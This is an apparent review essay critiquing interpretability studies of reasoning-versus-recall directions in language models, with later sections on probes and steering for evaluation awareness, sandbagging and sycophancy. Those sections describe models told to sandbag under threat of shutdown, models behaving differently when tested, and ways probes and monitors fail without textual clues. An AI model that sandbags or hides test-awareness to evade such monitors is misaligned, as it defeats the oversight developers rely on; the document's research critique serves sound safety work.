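MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o score each question for reasoning from 0 to 1, and classified those above 0.5 as reasoning questions.

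The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version also trained to follow instructions. In all eight models, hidden states for reasoning questions mostly pointed along the direction and those for recall questions mostly pointed against it, most clearly in the middle layers. In three of the four families, the two versions gave very similar results at every layer, so the direction probably forms before instruction training.

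Splitting MMLU-Pro in two is better than using a separate dataset for each kind of reasoning, because the two halves have the same layout and number of options, so neither feature can separate them. The same direction also works for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and in several languages. A probe that had only learned to recognise one dataset or language could not work across all of these.

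A question's position along the direction also correlated with its reasoning score. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which require both recalling functions and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two groups. Hong and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and recall as the ends of a spectrum.

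The projections may well rise smoothly with the score, as the researchers report, but two separate clusters could produce correlations of much the same size. Suppose that half of the questions have high scores and high projections, the other half have low scores and low projections, and the order within each half is random. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the average rank in each half is 0.25 away from the middle, so the covariance is 0.25² = 0.0625. Dividing by the variance of the ranks, 1/12, gives a correlation of 0.75. If many questions share the same score, as they do here, the correlation can be even higher.

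The programming result is also ambiguous. None of the six sets used to define the direction involves writing programs, so there is no reason to expect programming problems to fall at either end. They could fall near the middle because they require both reasoning and recall, or because they resemble neither group.

### What the reasoning score measures

Under its instructions, GPT-4o should add 0.5 to a question's score if the question contains numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step, and 0.2 for a unit conversion. It should subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. If GPT-4o follows these rules literally, a question with numbers and one calculation step scores 0.8 and counts as reasoning, while a question with one step and no numbers scores 0.3 and counts as recall.

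Under the instructions, inference from humanities knowledge also scores 0. One worked example is a legal problem about whether a landlord must compensate an injured neighbour. It is described as needing several steps of reasoning but scores 0.35, which puts it in the recall group. The label therefore partly separates numerical questions from verbal ones.

In the published version, Hong and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human judgement. Three of the researchers scored 100 questions, and the average of their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's. They followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the check shows that people and GPT-4o apply the instructions similarly, but it cannot show that the instructions measure reasoning.

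Numbers could also explain why the direction works across languages and formats. All the GSM8K and MGSM questions are mathematical word problems, and digits look much the same in German as in English. A network that represents whether a question needs a calculation would separate these problems from factual questions in any language. Hong and colleagues argue that separation across formats, subjects and languages rules out superficial patterns in the wording. It rules out many of them, but not the presence of numbers, and they did not test how well a classifier could do from the text alone.

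Another problem is that the researchers find the direction by comparing two kinds of question, but draw a conclusion about two ways of answering the same question. They define memorisation as failure to generalise, as when a model solves a familiar problem but fails after someone changes the numbers. The recall questions do not involve memorisation in this sense. Nobody can work out the capital of the United States from first principles, so answering from memory is the right approach.

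### Steering towards reasoning or recall

The steering experiments test whether the models use the direction. Hong and colleagues added α*r* to the hidden state of every token in a question at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall questions, and chose the size of α by trying steps of 0.05 on separate validation questions.

Across four base models and six sets of questions, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. Gemma 2 9B had the largest gains. Its accuracy rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, but only from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent on GSM8K. Mistral 7B improved by 0.9 points on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro and not at all on MGSM.

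The tuning makes this consistency less impressive. If steering does not help on the validation questions, the researchers can choose a very small α, so large losses on the test questions are unlikely for any direction. A fair control would tune random directions the same way and compare the gains. The appendix covers how the researchers chose α and split the data, but it does not include this control.

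Steering may also have raised Gemma's scores by making it reach a final choice sooner, without improving its reasoning or recall. The researchers let the models write only 200 tokens per answer. Steering towards recall raised Gemma's accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro from 37.5 to 50.1 per cent, about as much as steering towards reasoning helped on the other half. On the four other sets, its gains were between 0 and 1.6 points. Steering in opposite directions therefore helped by a similar amount on one benchmark and very little elsewhere, which suggests an effect other than better reasoning or recall. The researchers do not report answer lengths or how many answers reached the token limit, so it is hard to tell whether faster answers explain the gains.

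A stronger result comes from varying α over positive and negative values. All four models did better on GSM8K as α increased from zero, and better on the recall half of MMLU-Pro as α decreased from zero. A push that only disrupted the models would tend to lower accuracy in both directions. If a random vector were equally likely to help or harm each task, independently in each model, the probability of all four models showing this pattern by chance would be 1/4⁴, or 1 in 256. The direction is therefore probably related to what the models do with these questions.

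The steering results do not show that the direction selects between two mechanisms. A model may represent how likely a question is to need a calculation, and that estimate may affect what it writes next. Raising the estimate would then improve answers to word problems and worsen answers to factual questions, even if the same components handled both. Hong and colleagues give a formula for ablating the direction but report results only for steering.

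### Familiar problems with new numbers

The most interesting experiment uses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by generating 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. A model that has memorised the GSM8K problems should do worse on the new versions. This comparison comes much closer to the original question because the two sets differ more in familiarity than in wording.

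Steering towards reasoning improved accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Steering towards recall generally reduced accuracy on both, but the drop was larger on GSM-Symbolic, and accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly at α = −0.05. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and could still answer some of them from memory when steering suppressed reasoning.

That explanation is plausible, and the mode hypothesis predicts the result. But less familiar problems may also be harder for a model, and any disturbance may reduce performance more on harder problems. Intervening along random directions would help distinguish these explanations, because it should harm performance on both sets about equally if the effect is specific to recall. The hypothesis also predicts that each original problem lies closer to the recall end than its variants. The researchers could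 have checked this from the hidden states, but they report no such comparison.

### Correcting answers that were already wrong

Hong and colleagues also looked at MMLU-Pro questions whose hidden states fell on the wrong side of the boundary, such as recall questions with hidden states like those of reasoning questions. They kept 184 that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly, then steered the hidden states for each one towards the side that matched its label. The model then answered 21 per cent of them correctly, or about 39 questions.

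Accuracy on these questions could not have fallen, because the researchers had selected only questions the model answered incorrectly. Any disturbance that changed some of the answers would probably correct a few. A model picking at random from the nine other options would get 11 per cent right, and one with some relevant knowledge would do better. Sahoo and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-14B along random directions corrected 31.7 per cent of its wrong answers, but that figure comes from very few questions with fewer options and is not a direct baseline for Llama.

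The 21 per cent is informative only alongside the recovery rate for random vectors on the same 184 questions and the rate at which the same steering makes Llama answer wrongly on mismatched questions it had answered correctly. Without the second figure, it is unclear whether the steering improves the model's answers or only changes them.

One of the published examples does look like a change of method. Llama was asked for the speed of a sound wave with frequency 4*f*, given that a wave with frequency *f* travels at speed *v*. Before steering, it tried to calculate the answer from the wavelength and wrongly answered *v*/4. After steering towards recall, it wrote that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency and correctly answered *v*. The question's wording cannot explain the difference because it was the same both times. But this is one of only two published examples, and a count of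 how often the written method changed would be much better evidence.

### What a text-only baseline can show

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested how much of the separation a classifier could reproduce from the text of the questions. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. Nabi first compared mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark with factual questions from PopQA. The mathematics problems were much longer, and a classifier given only the number of tokens in each prompt separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994.

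To reduce this confound, Nabi first tried pairing problems of nearly the same length, but this left only 20 examples. Nabi then added examples from two more benchmarks and matched the two groups by length in ten-token ranges, so their length distributions were similar. The final dataset contained 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions.

Nabi then trained a text classifier with TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to those that appear in few other prompts. The method doesn't use word order or the meanings of words.

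| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, before matching | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Prompt length, after matching | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF), after matching | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Difference-in-means direction, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.488 | 0.482 |

Length matching removed most of the first confound, but question type could still be identified from vocabulary. On 400 prompts, the word-frequency classifier made 16 mistakes and the best hidden-state direction made one. Nabi concludes that the hidden states contain more information about question type than word statistics do, but acknowledges that the labels are still tied to vocabulary and subject.

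The 15 extra correct answers can be explained without a reasoning mode. In each round of cross-validation, the TF-IDF classifier learned from only 320 prompts, so it could not use words that did not appear in them. Qwen3-0.6B learned from far more text and can represent "pencils" and "notebooks" as similar things that appear in school word problems. The results by layer also favour a simple explanation, because the hidden-state direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 at the first layer, almost the same as TF-IDF's. The network has done very little processing by then, so the direction was probably picking up vocabulary or format.

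Nabi also found that a single direction classified the prompts as well as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions, and took this as evidence against several separate signals. But a difference in means combines every average difference between the groups into one vector. Suppose one dimension records whether a prompt contains digits and another records whether it describes a scene. If reasoning questions average (1, 1) and recall questions average (0, 0), the difference is (1, 1), a single direction that combines two unrelated features. The same applies to Hong and colleagues' single direction. Both of Nabi's classifiers were essentially perfect, so the full probe had no room to do better.

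A high text-only baseline shows that the text is enough to explain the hidden-state result, but not that the network lacks separate modes. The hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt and the network's fixed weights. If the network switches to recall for some questions, something in the text must trigger the switch, so a good enough text classifier could predict the mode. Nabi's 0.991 is therefore possible whether or not the network has separate modes.

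A weak baseline can also mislead. After length matching, the hidden states scored 1.000 and prompt length alone scored 0.664. If prompt length had been the only baseline, that gap would have looked like evidence of something deeper than surface features of the text. TF-IDF closed nearly all of the gap, and a stronger text classifier, such as one built on another language model, might close the rest. Even if the hidden states still did better, the extra information could concern the meaning of the question rather than how the network answers it.

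Researchers could avoid this problem by making the text unrelated to the mode. For instance, they could write several hundred new mathematics problems, choose half at random, and train a model until it had memorised those answers. Nothing in the text, including its vocabulary and subject, would then indicate which half a problem belonged to, so a text-only classifier would perform at chance on problems it had not seen. If a probe on the model's hidden states could still tell the two halves apart, it would be detecting an effect of memorisation. That effect might only reflect whether the model had seen the problem before, so researchers would still need interventions to find out whether it used a different mechanism to answer the memorised problems.

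### The direction after reinforcement learning

If the direction marks a lasting division in the network, one might expect it to survive further training. Two studies tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. Their results were very different.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The two models' difference-in-means directions had an average cosine of 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. The lowest cosine was 0.17, near the middle of the network. A new probe trained on the second model still separated reasoning from recall with an AUROC of 1.000.

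Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B and measured the direction during training. By the end it had turned by only 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 degrees in the larger one. The original direction could also still classify hidden states from the trained models. Its accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one. These tests contradict Nabi's statement that the team had assumed the direction was stable without testing it directly.

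The two results don't contradict each other. Xia and colleagues used a low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. Nabi did not control how the public model was trained and could not say which part of its training rotated the direction. The studies also used models of different sizes, and Xia and colleagues worked only with the final layer.

Even in Nabi's comparison, the direction changed only partly. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.45 is a strong resemblance. The two models' final-layer states for the same prompt also had an average cosine of only 0.49, so the reasoning direction may have turned along with the rest of the hidden state.

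A rotation like this need not change how the network works. If training rotated every hidden state in the same way and adjusted the later layers to match, the network would compute the same answers by the same steps, but the cosine between the old and new directions could take any value. Nabi acknowledges that the study cannot separate a general change of coordinates from a change specific to reasoning and recall. The study also did not test whether the old direction still separated reasoning from recall in the new hidden states. With a cosine of 0.45, the old direction would keep 45 per cent of the distance between the new class means, which may or may not be enough to separate the classes.

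The direction's stability matters to anyone who wants to reuse it, but it is only weak evidence for separate modes. The prompts were the same before and after training, so a new probe could tell the reasoning prompts from the recall prompts in any network that still represented their vocabulary and subject.

Xia and colleagues measured stability because their training method depends on it. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. For each answer, the method averages the hidden states and projects the average onto the direction. Answers with a positive projection count as reasoning and get a bonus for being different from other reasoning answers. The rest count as memorisation and get a penalty for being far from the reasoning answers.

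After training with this method, Qwen3-4B solved 83.0 per cent of the problems on MATH-500, compared with 77.4 per cent under standard training and 79.5 per cent under the best competing method. On GSM-Symbolic it scored 93 per cent, against 85 for the best alternative. All the training problems were mathematical, so it is not obvious why rewarding answers along the direction would help if the direction only identified questions with numbers in them.

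But the researchers did not test the method with a random direction. Accuracy fell each time they removed one part of the method, including the division of answers into two groups. This shows that dividing the answers helped, but an arbitrary division might have helped too, for example by encouraging more varied answers. It is also unclear why a projection of zero should mark the boundary between reasoning and memorisation. Adding the same vector to every hidden state would leave the difference in means unchanged but could move all the projections above or below zero. By this measure, 60 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, counted as memorisation even after training, which is hard to believe because these problems usually take many steps to solve.

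### Recall and reasoning prompts built from the same facts

Another way to control for subject matter is to build both kinds of prompt from the same facts. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of a country, its capital and its continent. The recall prompt for France asks for its capital. The reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Both prompts are about geography, so a difference between the groups cannot come from one being about geography and the other about mathematics.

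The researchers recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt and looked for components that responded differently to reasoning and factual recall prompts. About 74 per cent of the attention heads and roughly a third of the neurons did. They then disabled the components associated with each task and measured the change in performance.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
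|---|---|---|
| Associated with recall | −15% | −2% |
| Associated with reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This result has the form of a double dissociation, which neither Hong and colleagues nor Nabi attempted. Disabling random components had little effect. If the result is sound, it is much better evidence for separate mechanisms than a direction that separates the prompts.

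The prompts match less closely than the design suggests. The recall prompt about France has 6 words and the reasoning prompt has 17, although the researchers say they balanced length. The reasoning prompt also contains its own answer, "Europe", so the model could copy it. The model could also recall that Paris is in Europe without using the stated facts, in which case the "reasoning" prompt would test recall.

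The reasoning set also included puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which have no matching recall prompts. In one, the model has to translate new sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, using example sentences with English translations. The researchers describe the 14 per cent fall in reasoning as a fall on these puzzles, so the most important comparison may be between capital cities and Chickasaw grammar. That would bring back the confound that the paired prompts were meant to remove. Disabling components that help the model read unfamiliar languages would lower performance on the puzzles but not on the capital-city questions, whether or not those components do any reasoning.

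The sample is also very small, with 30 prompts of each kind. If the percentages refer to accuracy on these prompts, a 15-point fall is four or five prompts. A 2-point fall is less than one prompt, so the figures must be averages over several runs or measure something else. The paper does not give the accuracy before the intervention, which would help to establish what the percentages mean.

The layer results also don't fit Fartale and colleagues' conclusion that early and middle layers support recall while later layers support reasoning. When they checked which layers had a consistent preference across different subsets of the data, layers 1, 2 and 18 preferred reasoning, while layers 19 and 25, near the end of the 28-layer network, preferred recall. The abstract reports the same pattern in the Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the methods describe experiments only on Qwen, and the conclusion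 lists the other two as future work.

A larger study could keep the idea of shared facts and fix the prompts. Every prompt could ask which continent a city is in, with half using real cities and half using invented ones. Within each half, some prompts would state the city's continent, and others would state the city's country and that country's continent, so that the model had to combine two facts. The model could not recall the answers for invented cities, and only the second kind of prompt would require inference. Differences in subject and question format would be much less plausible explanations if disabling one set of components damaged those inferences but spared direct copying, and disabling another set damaged answers about real cities when the prompt omitted the relevant facts.

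## Being tested, sandbagging and sycophancy: probes that read the prompt

Developers test a language model before releasing it and hope it will behave the same way in use. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave differently during the test, which would make the results misleading. Several groups have therefore searched hidden states for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Others have trained probes to detect sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

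These probes often score well because the text reveals the label. Test questions are recognizable as such, and a model told to sandbag has that instruction in its prompt. Most of the probes do much worse when researchers remove these clues. Steering provides better evidence that some models use information about being tested, but a model can use that information without having a separate mechanism for processing tests.

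### A probe for being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They gave the model each question twice, once with a prewritten answer affirming that it was being evaluated and once with one denying it. The probe is the difference between the mean hidden states at the two kinds of answer, much like the sleeper-agent detector. Its training data contain no benchmark questions or requests from real users.

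Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each drawn from either testing or deployment. At layer 23 of 80, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifying by prompt length gave 0.584, by the number of special characters 0.598, and by a random direction 0.517. The probe also generalised to other sources better than five alternatives did, including mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and real ChatGPT requests from WildChat. They conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not just relying on spurious correlations.

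Their baselines did not include a vocabulary baseline, which did nearly as well as the hidden states in Nabi's study of reasoning and recall. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone and separated the same 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, so "choice" and "would" indicate a test, while "write" and "me" indicate a real request. Noël acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because the word classifier learned from labelled prompts in this dataset and the probe did not. But any direction that correlates with format or source will score well on these prompts. The other datasets have the same weakness, since their test prompts came from benchmarks and the rest from collections of ordinary requests.

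The random baseline was also too easy to beat. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers by its AUROC on these prompts, but tried random directions only at that layer. Noël ran a fairer control on probes that Archit Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. Noël made meaningless directions by choosing at random, for each question, which answer's hidden state to subtract from the other, and then picked the best layer for these directions too. On average, their AUROCs were 70 to 116 per cent as far from chance as those of the published probes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC was 0.19 away from 0.5, while the meaningless directions were 0.20 or 0.22 away, depending on the prompt format. Nguyen and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.316 away, but that model has more than twice as many layers to choose from, so it needs its own control.

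Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering. They told Llama that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and instructed it to get as many questions about hazardous knowledge wrong as possible. Accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, so they suggest that Llama does not use this representation when it sandbags. They may be right, but they had explicitly told Llama to answer wrongly, and it could follow that instruction without representing a test.

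Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many candidate concepts, worked better and recovered up to 25 per cent of the lost accuracy. But a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as a control, recovered 21.8 per cent, so much of the benefit may have come from disrupting the model. Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model that it was in deployment and had no reason to fear shutdown recovered 83 per cent.

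### Crossing context with format

In the usual datasets, evaluation prompts are laid out like a benchmark and deployment prompts are not. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format by adding two groups of prompts. One is user requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions. The other is opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday conversations.

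Devbunova first trained a standard probe on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, using the last-token hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova matched the two groups by length, as Nabi did. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova then trained a second, "paired" probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

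| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests (ShareGPT) | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe depended on layout. Rewriting the user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so formality was not the cause. DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in answers in some of the benchmark-style rewrites. Removing these answers raised the proportion classified as evaluation from 55–70 per cent to about 94 per cent, perhaps because the prompts then looked more like real benchmark questions.

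Devbunova treats the 94.5 per cent as false positives, but this is debatable. A request with four lettered options looks like a test question, and users seldom write that way. Even a model that was very good at recognising tests would probably take it for one, because the label is based on the prompt's history and nothing in the text reveals that it began as a user's request.

The MuTual prompts have the opposite problem. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted its dialogues from English listening exams for Chinese students. A model reads part of a conversation and chooses the most logical of four replies. Devbunova used only the first turn, leaving out the four replies and most of the conversation. In one first turn, a man tells a woman she has forgotten her phone. In another, a restaurant employee asks whether a customer has a reservation. Neither is recognisably a test, so the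 standard probe's score of 0 per cent is not obviously a failure.

### What the paired probe learned

The paired probe more likely learned to recognise the prompts' sources, although Devbunova argues that it learned the underlying concept of evaluation. If most MuTual openings contain no sign of a test, a probe that had learned the concept would be unlikely to classify all of them as evaluation, as this one did. Devbunova trained it on 80 per cent of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20 per cent, so every source in the test set also appeared in training.

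The prompts' sources are probably easy to recognise. MuTual uses the simple English of a language exam, and its opening lines are shorter than the other prompts because the length matching covered only the two ordinary groups. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style user requests, and its questions may differ in style from those in MMLU. The 7.2 per cent error rate on these requests also comes from a small sample. Across layers, the rate is 4.8, 6.0 or 7.2 per cent, which would correspond to four, five or six errors on about 83 prompts.

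If each group forms a tight cluster, a linear probe could easily combine the sources, because a hyperplane can divide the four clusters in any way. One could test this by training a third probe on an arbitrary grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary requests on one side, and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If this probe also scored close to 100 per cent, the paired probe's success would not be evidence that it detects evaluation.

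A better test would use prompts from sources that contributed nothing to training. Devbunova ran a similar test, applying both probes to 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that measure whether models refuse such requests. Neither probe classified any of the requests as evaluation, and Devbunova concludes that these probes are not suitable as general safety monitors. The result also casts doubt on the claim that the paired probe learned what evaluation is, since it classified every line of small talk from MuTual as a test but none of the prompts from these two safety benchmarks.

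The harmful requests are also an imperfect test, because a real user might send the same words. In a fair set of free-form evaluation prompts, each prompt would contain something that lets a reader recognise it as a test. Researchers could have people sort the prompts first, then keep only those that most people identified correctly.

### Format as evidence of a test

A model can recognise a test only from its input, and format may be one of its best clues. Calling format a confound assumes that it plays no part in that recognition. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90 per cent of the stated reasons. In models near 12 billion, the share fell to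 about 60 per cent, and the models more often mentioned a familiar benchmark or the apparent purpose of the question.

Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers. They also estimated how much each token contributed to the decision in two models from the Phi-3 family. The most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45 per cent in the larger one. This fits the idea that smaller models rely on a few obvious clues. But they had asked every model to look for signs of a test, so the results do not show whether the models would do so unprompted.

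A probe that responds to layout could therefore be detecting the layout itself, which is one clue that the model is being tested, or the model's conclusion that it is being tested. That conclusion should not depend on any one clue, so a multiple-choice layout, a mention of an evaluator and an implausible scenario should all lead to a similar internal state. That state should also affect what the model does.

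### Matched prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe evaluation or deployment. For example, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and its partner tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between the mean hidden states for the two versions gives a direction that separated benchmark prompts from WildChat requests in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They argue that this direction is unlikely to reflect surface features, because the prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic.

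The matched pairs are an improvement, but the test prompts were not matched. They came from WildChat and MASK, an honesty benchmark, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that these sources differ in topic, style and length. A direction only slightly related to topic or layout could still separate them. The direction outperformed random directions, but that does not rule out topic or layout as the explanation. In the Olmo 3 models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers, where the direction ranked real requests as more test-like than benchmark prompts.

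Noël found that a direction built this way depends heavily on the wording of the pairs. Noël paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks into all 36 combinations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. About 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings and might represent evaluation, but most of each direction came from the phrasing.

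The wording determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which of the 36 combinations Noël used. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, both within this range.

### Rewriting prompts to look real

Researchers can also change how test-like a prompt is and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each one seven times to sound like a real request, and the researchers kept the version that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored as most like real use. The share of prompts the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8 to 26.4 per cent.

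Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.5 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by nearly 13 points. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are aware of evaluation and behave differently because of it.

But their own examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the original prompt asks the model to play a character with a motive to lie, while the rewritten one asks for advice. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude invents a technical problem, as the role requires. In the rewritten version, a user says they missed a deadline and asks what to tell their manager, and Claude advises them to be honest. A model could respond differently to these prompts even if it could not tell whether either was a test.

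The study also found that the larger the increase in a prompt's probe score, the more often the models' answers changed from deceptive to honest or to a refusal. This could have the same cause, because a more thorough rewrite may both raise the score and turn the role-play more fully into a request for advice. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the seven rewrites. Both would ask for advice, so a difference in honesty between them would be better evidence that the probe measures something the models respond to.

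### Steering towards evaluation or deployment

Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. Heidari and colleagues steered four models along the direction from the 16 pairs. GPT-5.4 then scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of being tested. Without steering, at least 94 per cent of answers scored 0 in nearly every model. Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B.

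The direction therefore affects what these models write. But it comes from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it may just make the models write about evaluation, even if they don't treat the situation as a test. The effect also may not be specific to evaluation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features for sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

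A better outcome measure is a behaviour unrelated to the word "evaluation". Tim Tian Hua and colleagues, who devised the 16 pairs, trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that steering this model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. This is good evidence that the model used the direction, since type hints do not mention evaluation. But Hua's team had trained the model to link type hints with evaluation, so the result does not show that ordinary models change their behaviour in the same way.

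Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether the same direction could reveal when a model classified a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it made that classification, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU questions. It appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench requests, and in 94.3 per cent when the prompt included a statement that the model was being evaluated. When the prompt included a statement that the model was not being evaluated, the rate was at most 0.9 per cent on every dataset.

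This labels each prompt by what the model did, not by where the prompt came from. Researchers can therefore compare prompts within a single dataset, where a probe gains nothing from recognising the source. Measured just before the model began its reasoning, the direction from the 16 pairs predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.477 on WildChat and a median of 0.485 across four datasets. The direction reached 0.931 on BBH, one of the four, but prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

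The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661. The Jacobian lens, a method that other researchers used to find evaluation-related concepts in Claude, reached 0.717.

Yet steering along the same 16-pair direction had a large effect. On WildChat, steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the symbol from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9 per cent. On HarmBench, the corresponding changes were from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent and from 5.0 to 0.2 per cent. Mere disruption would probably not produce such opposite effects. The direction could therefore change the model's behaviour even though it did not predict which prompts the model would treat as tests.

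This could happen if the model represents different kinds of test differently. The 16 pairs include a statement of who the model is talking to, but Donnelly and colleagues' model mostly relied on signs of a test question, such as a strict answer format. Both kinds of clue might affect the same later step, even if a statement about an evaluator doesn't produce an earlier state like the one a test-like format produces. Alternatively, training may have moved the relevant direction. The researchers built the probes on the original model and applied them to the trained one. Fitting a new probe to the trained model's hidden states would help to distinguish these explanations.

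These steering results support the claim that a model can use information about being tested, but not the claim that it has a separate processing mode for tests. None of the studies looked for a double dissociation between tests and ordinary use.

### When the text states the behaviour

Researchers who study sandbagging often produce it by telling a model to perform badly. A probe can then separate the sandbagging examples from the normal ones by detecting the instruction. The same problem arises when a model writes in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer. In both cases the text reveals which examples are sandbagging, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe could detect sandbagging that the text doesn't mention.

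*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured the effect of this leakage on probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The study filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, including system prompts and written reasoning, as researchers already do when they evaluate monitors that read only a model's output. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

Filtering results can be hard to interpret. If researchers discard only the hidden states at the revealing words, later positions may still contain the information, because attention carries it forward. The fall in AUROC would then underestimate how much the probe depends on the text. If they delete the words from the prompt, the model no longer has the instruction and may stop sandbagging.

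Training a model to show the behaviour without mentioning it avoids both problems. On models trained this way, the probes' score for sandbagging fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51, and their score for bias fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The sandbagging probe was therefore almost useless when neither the prompt nor the output described what the model was doing.

This is strong evidence that the high scores depended on text, but the hidden states may still contain a trace of sandbagging. A model instructed to fail may work differently internally from one that learned to fail during training, so a probe trained on the first could miss sandbagging in the second, even if both leave a clear trace. The low scores would then reflect this difference as well as the loss of textual clues.

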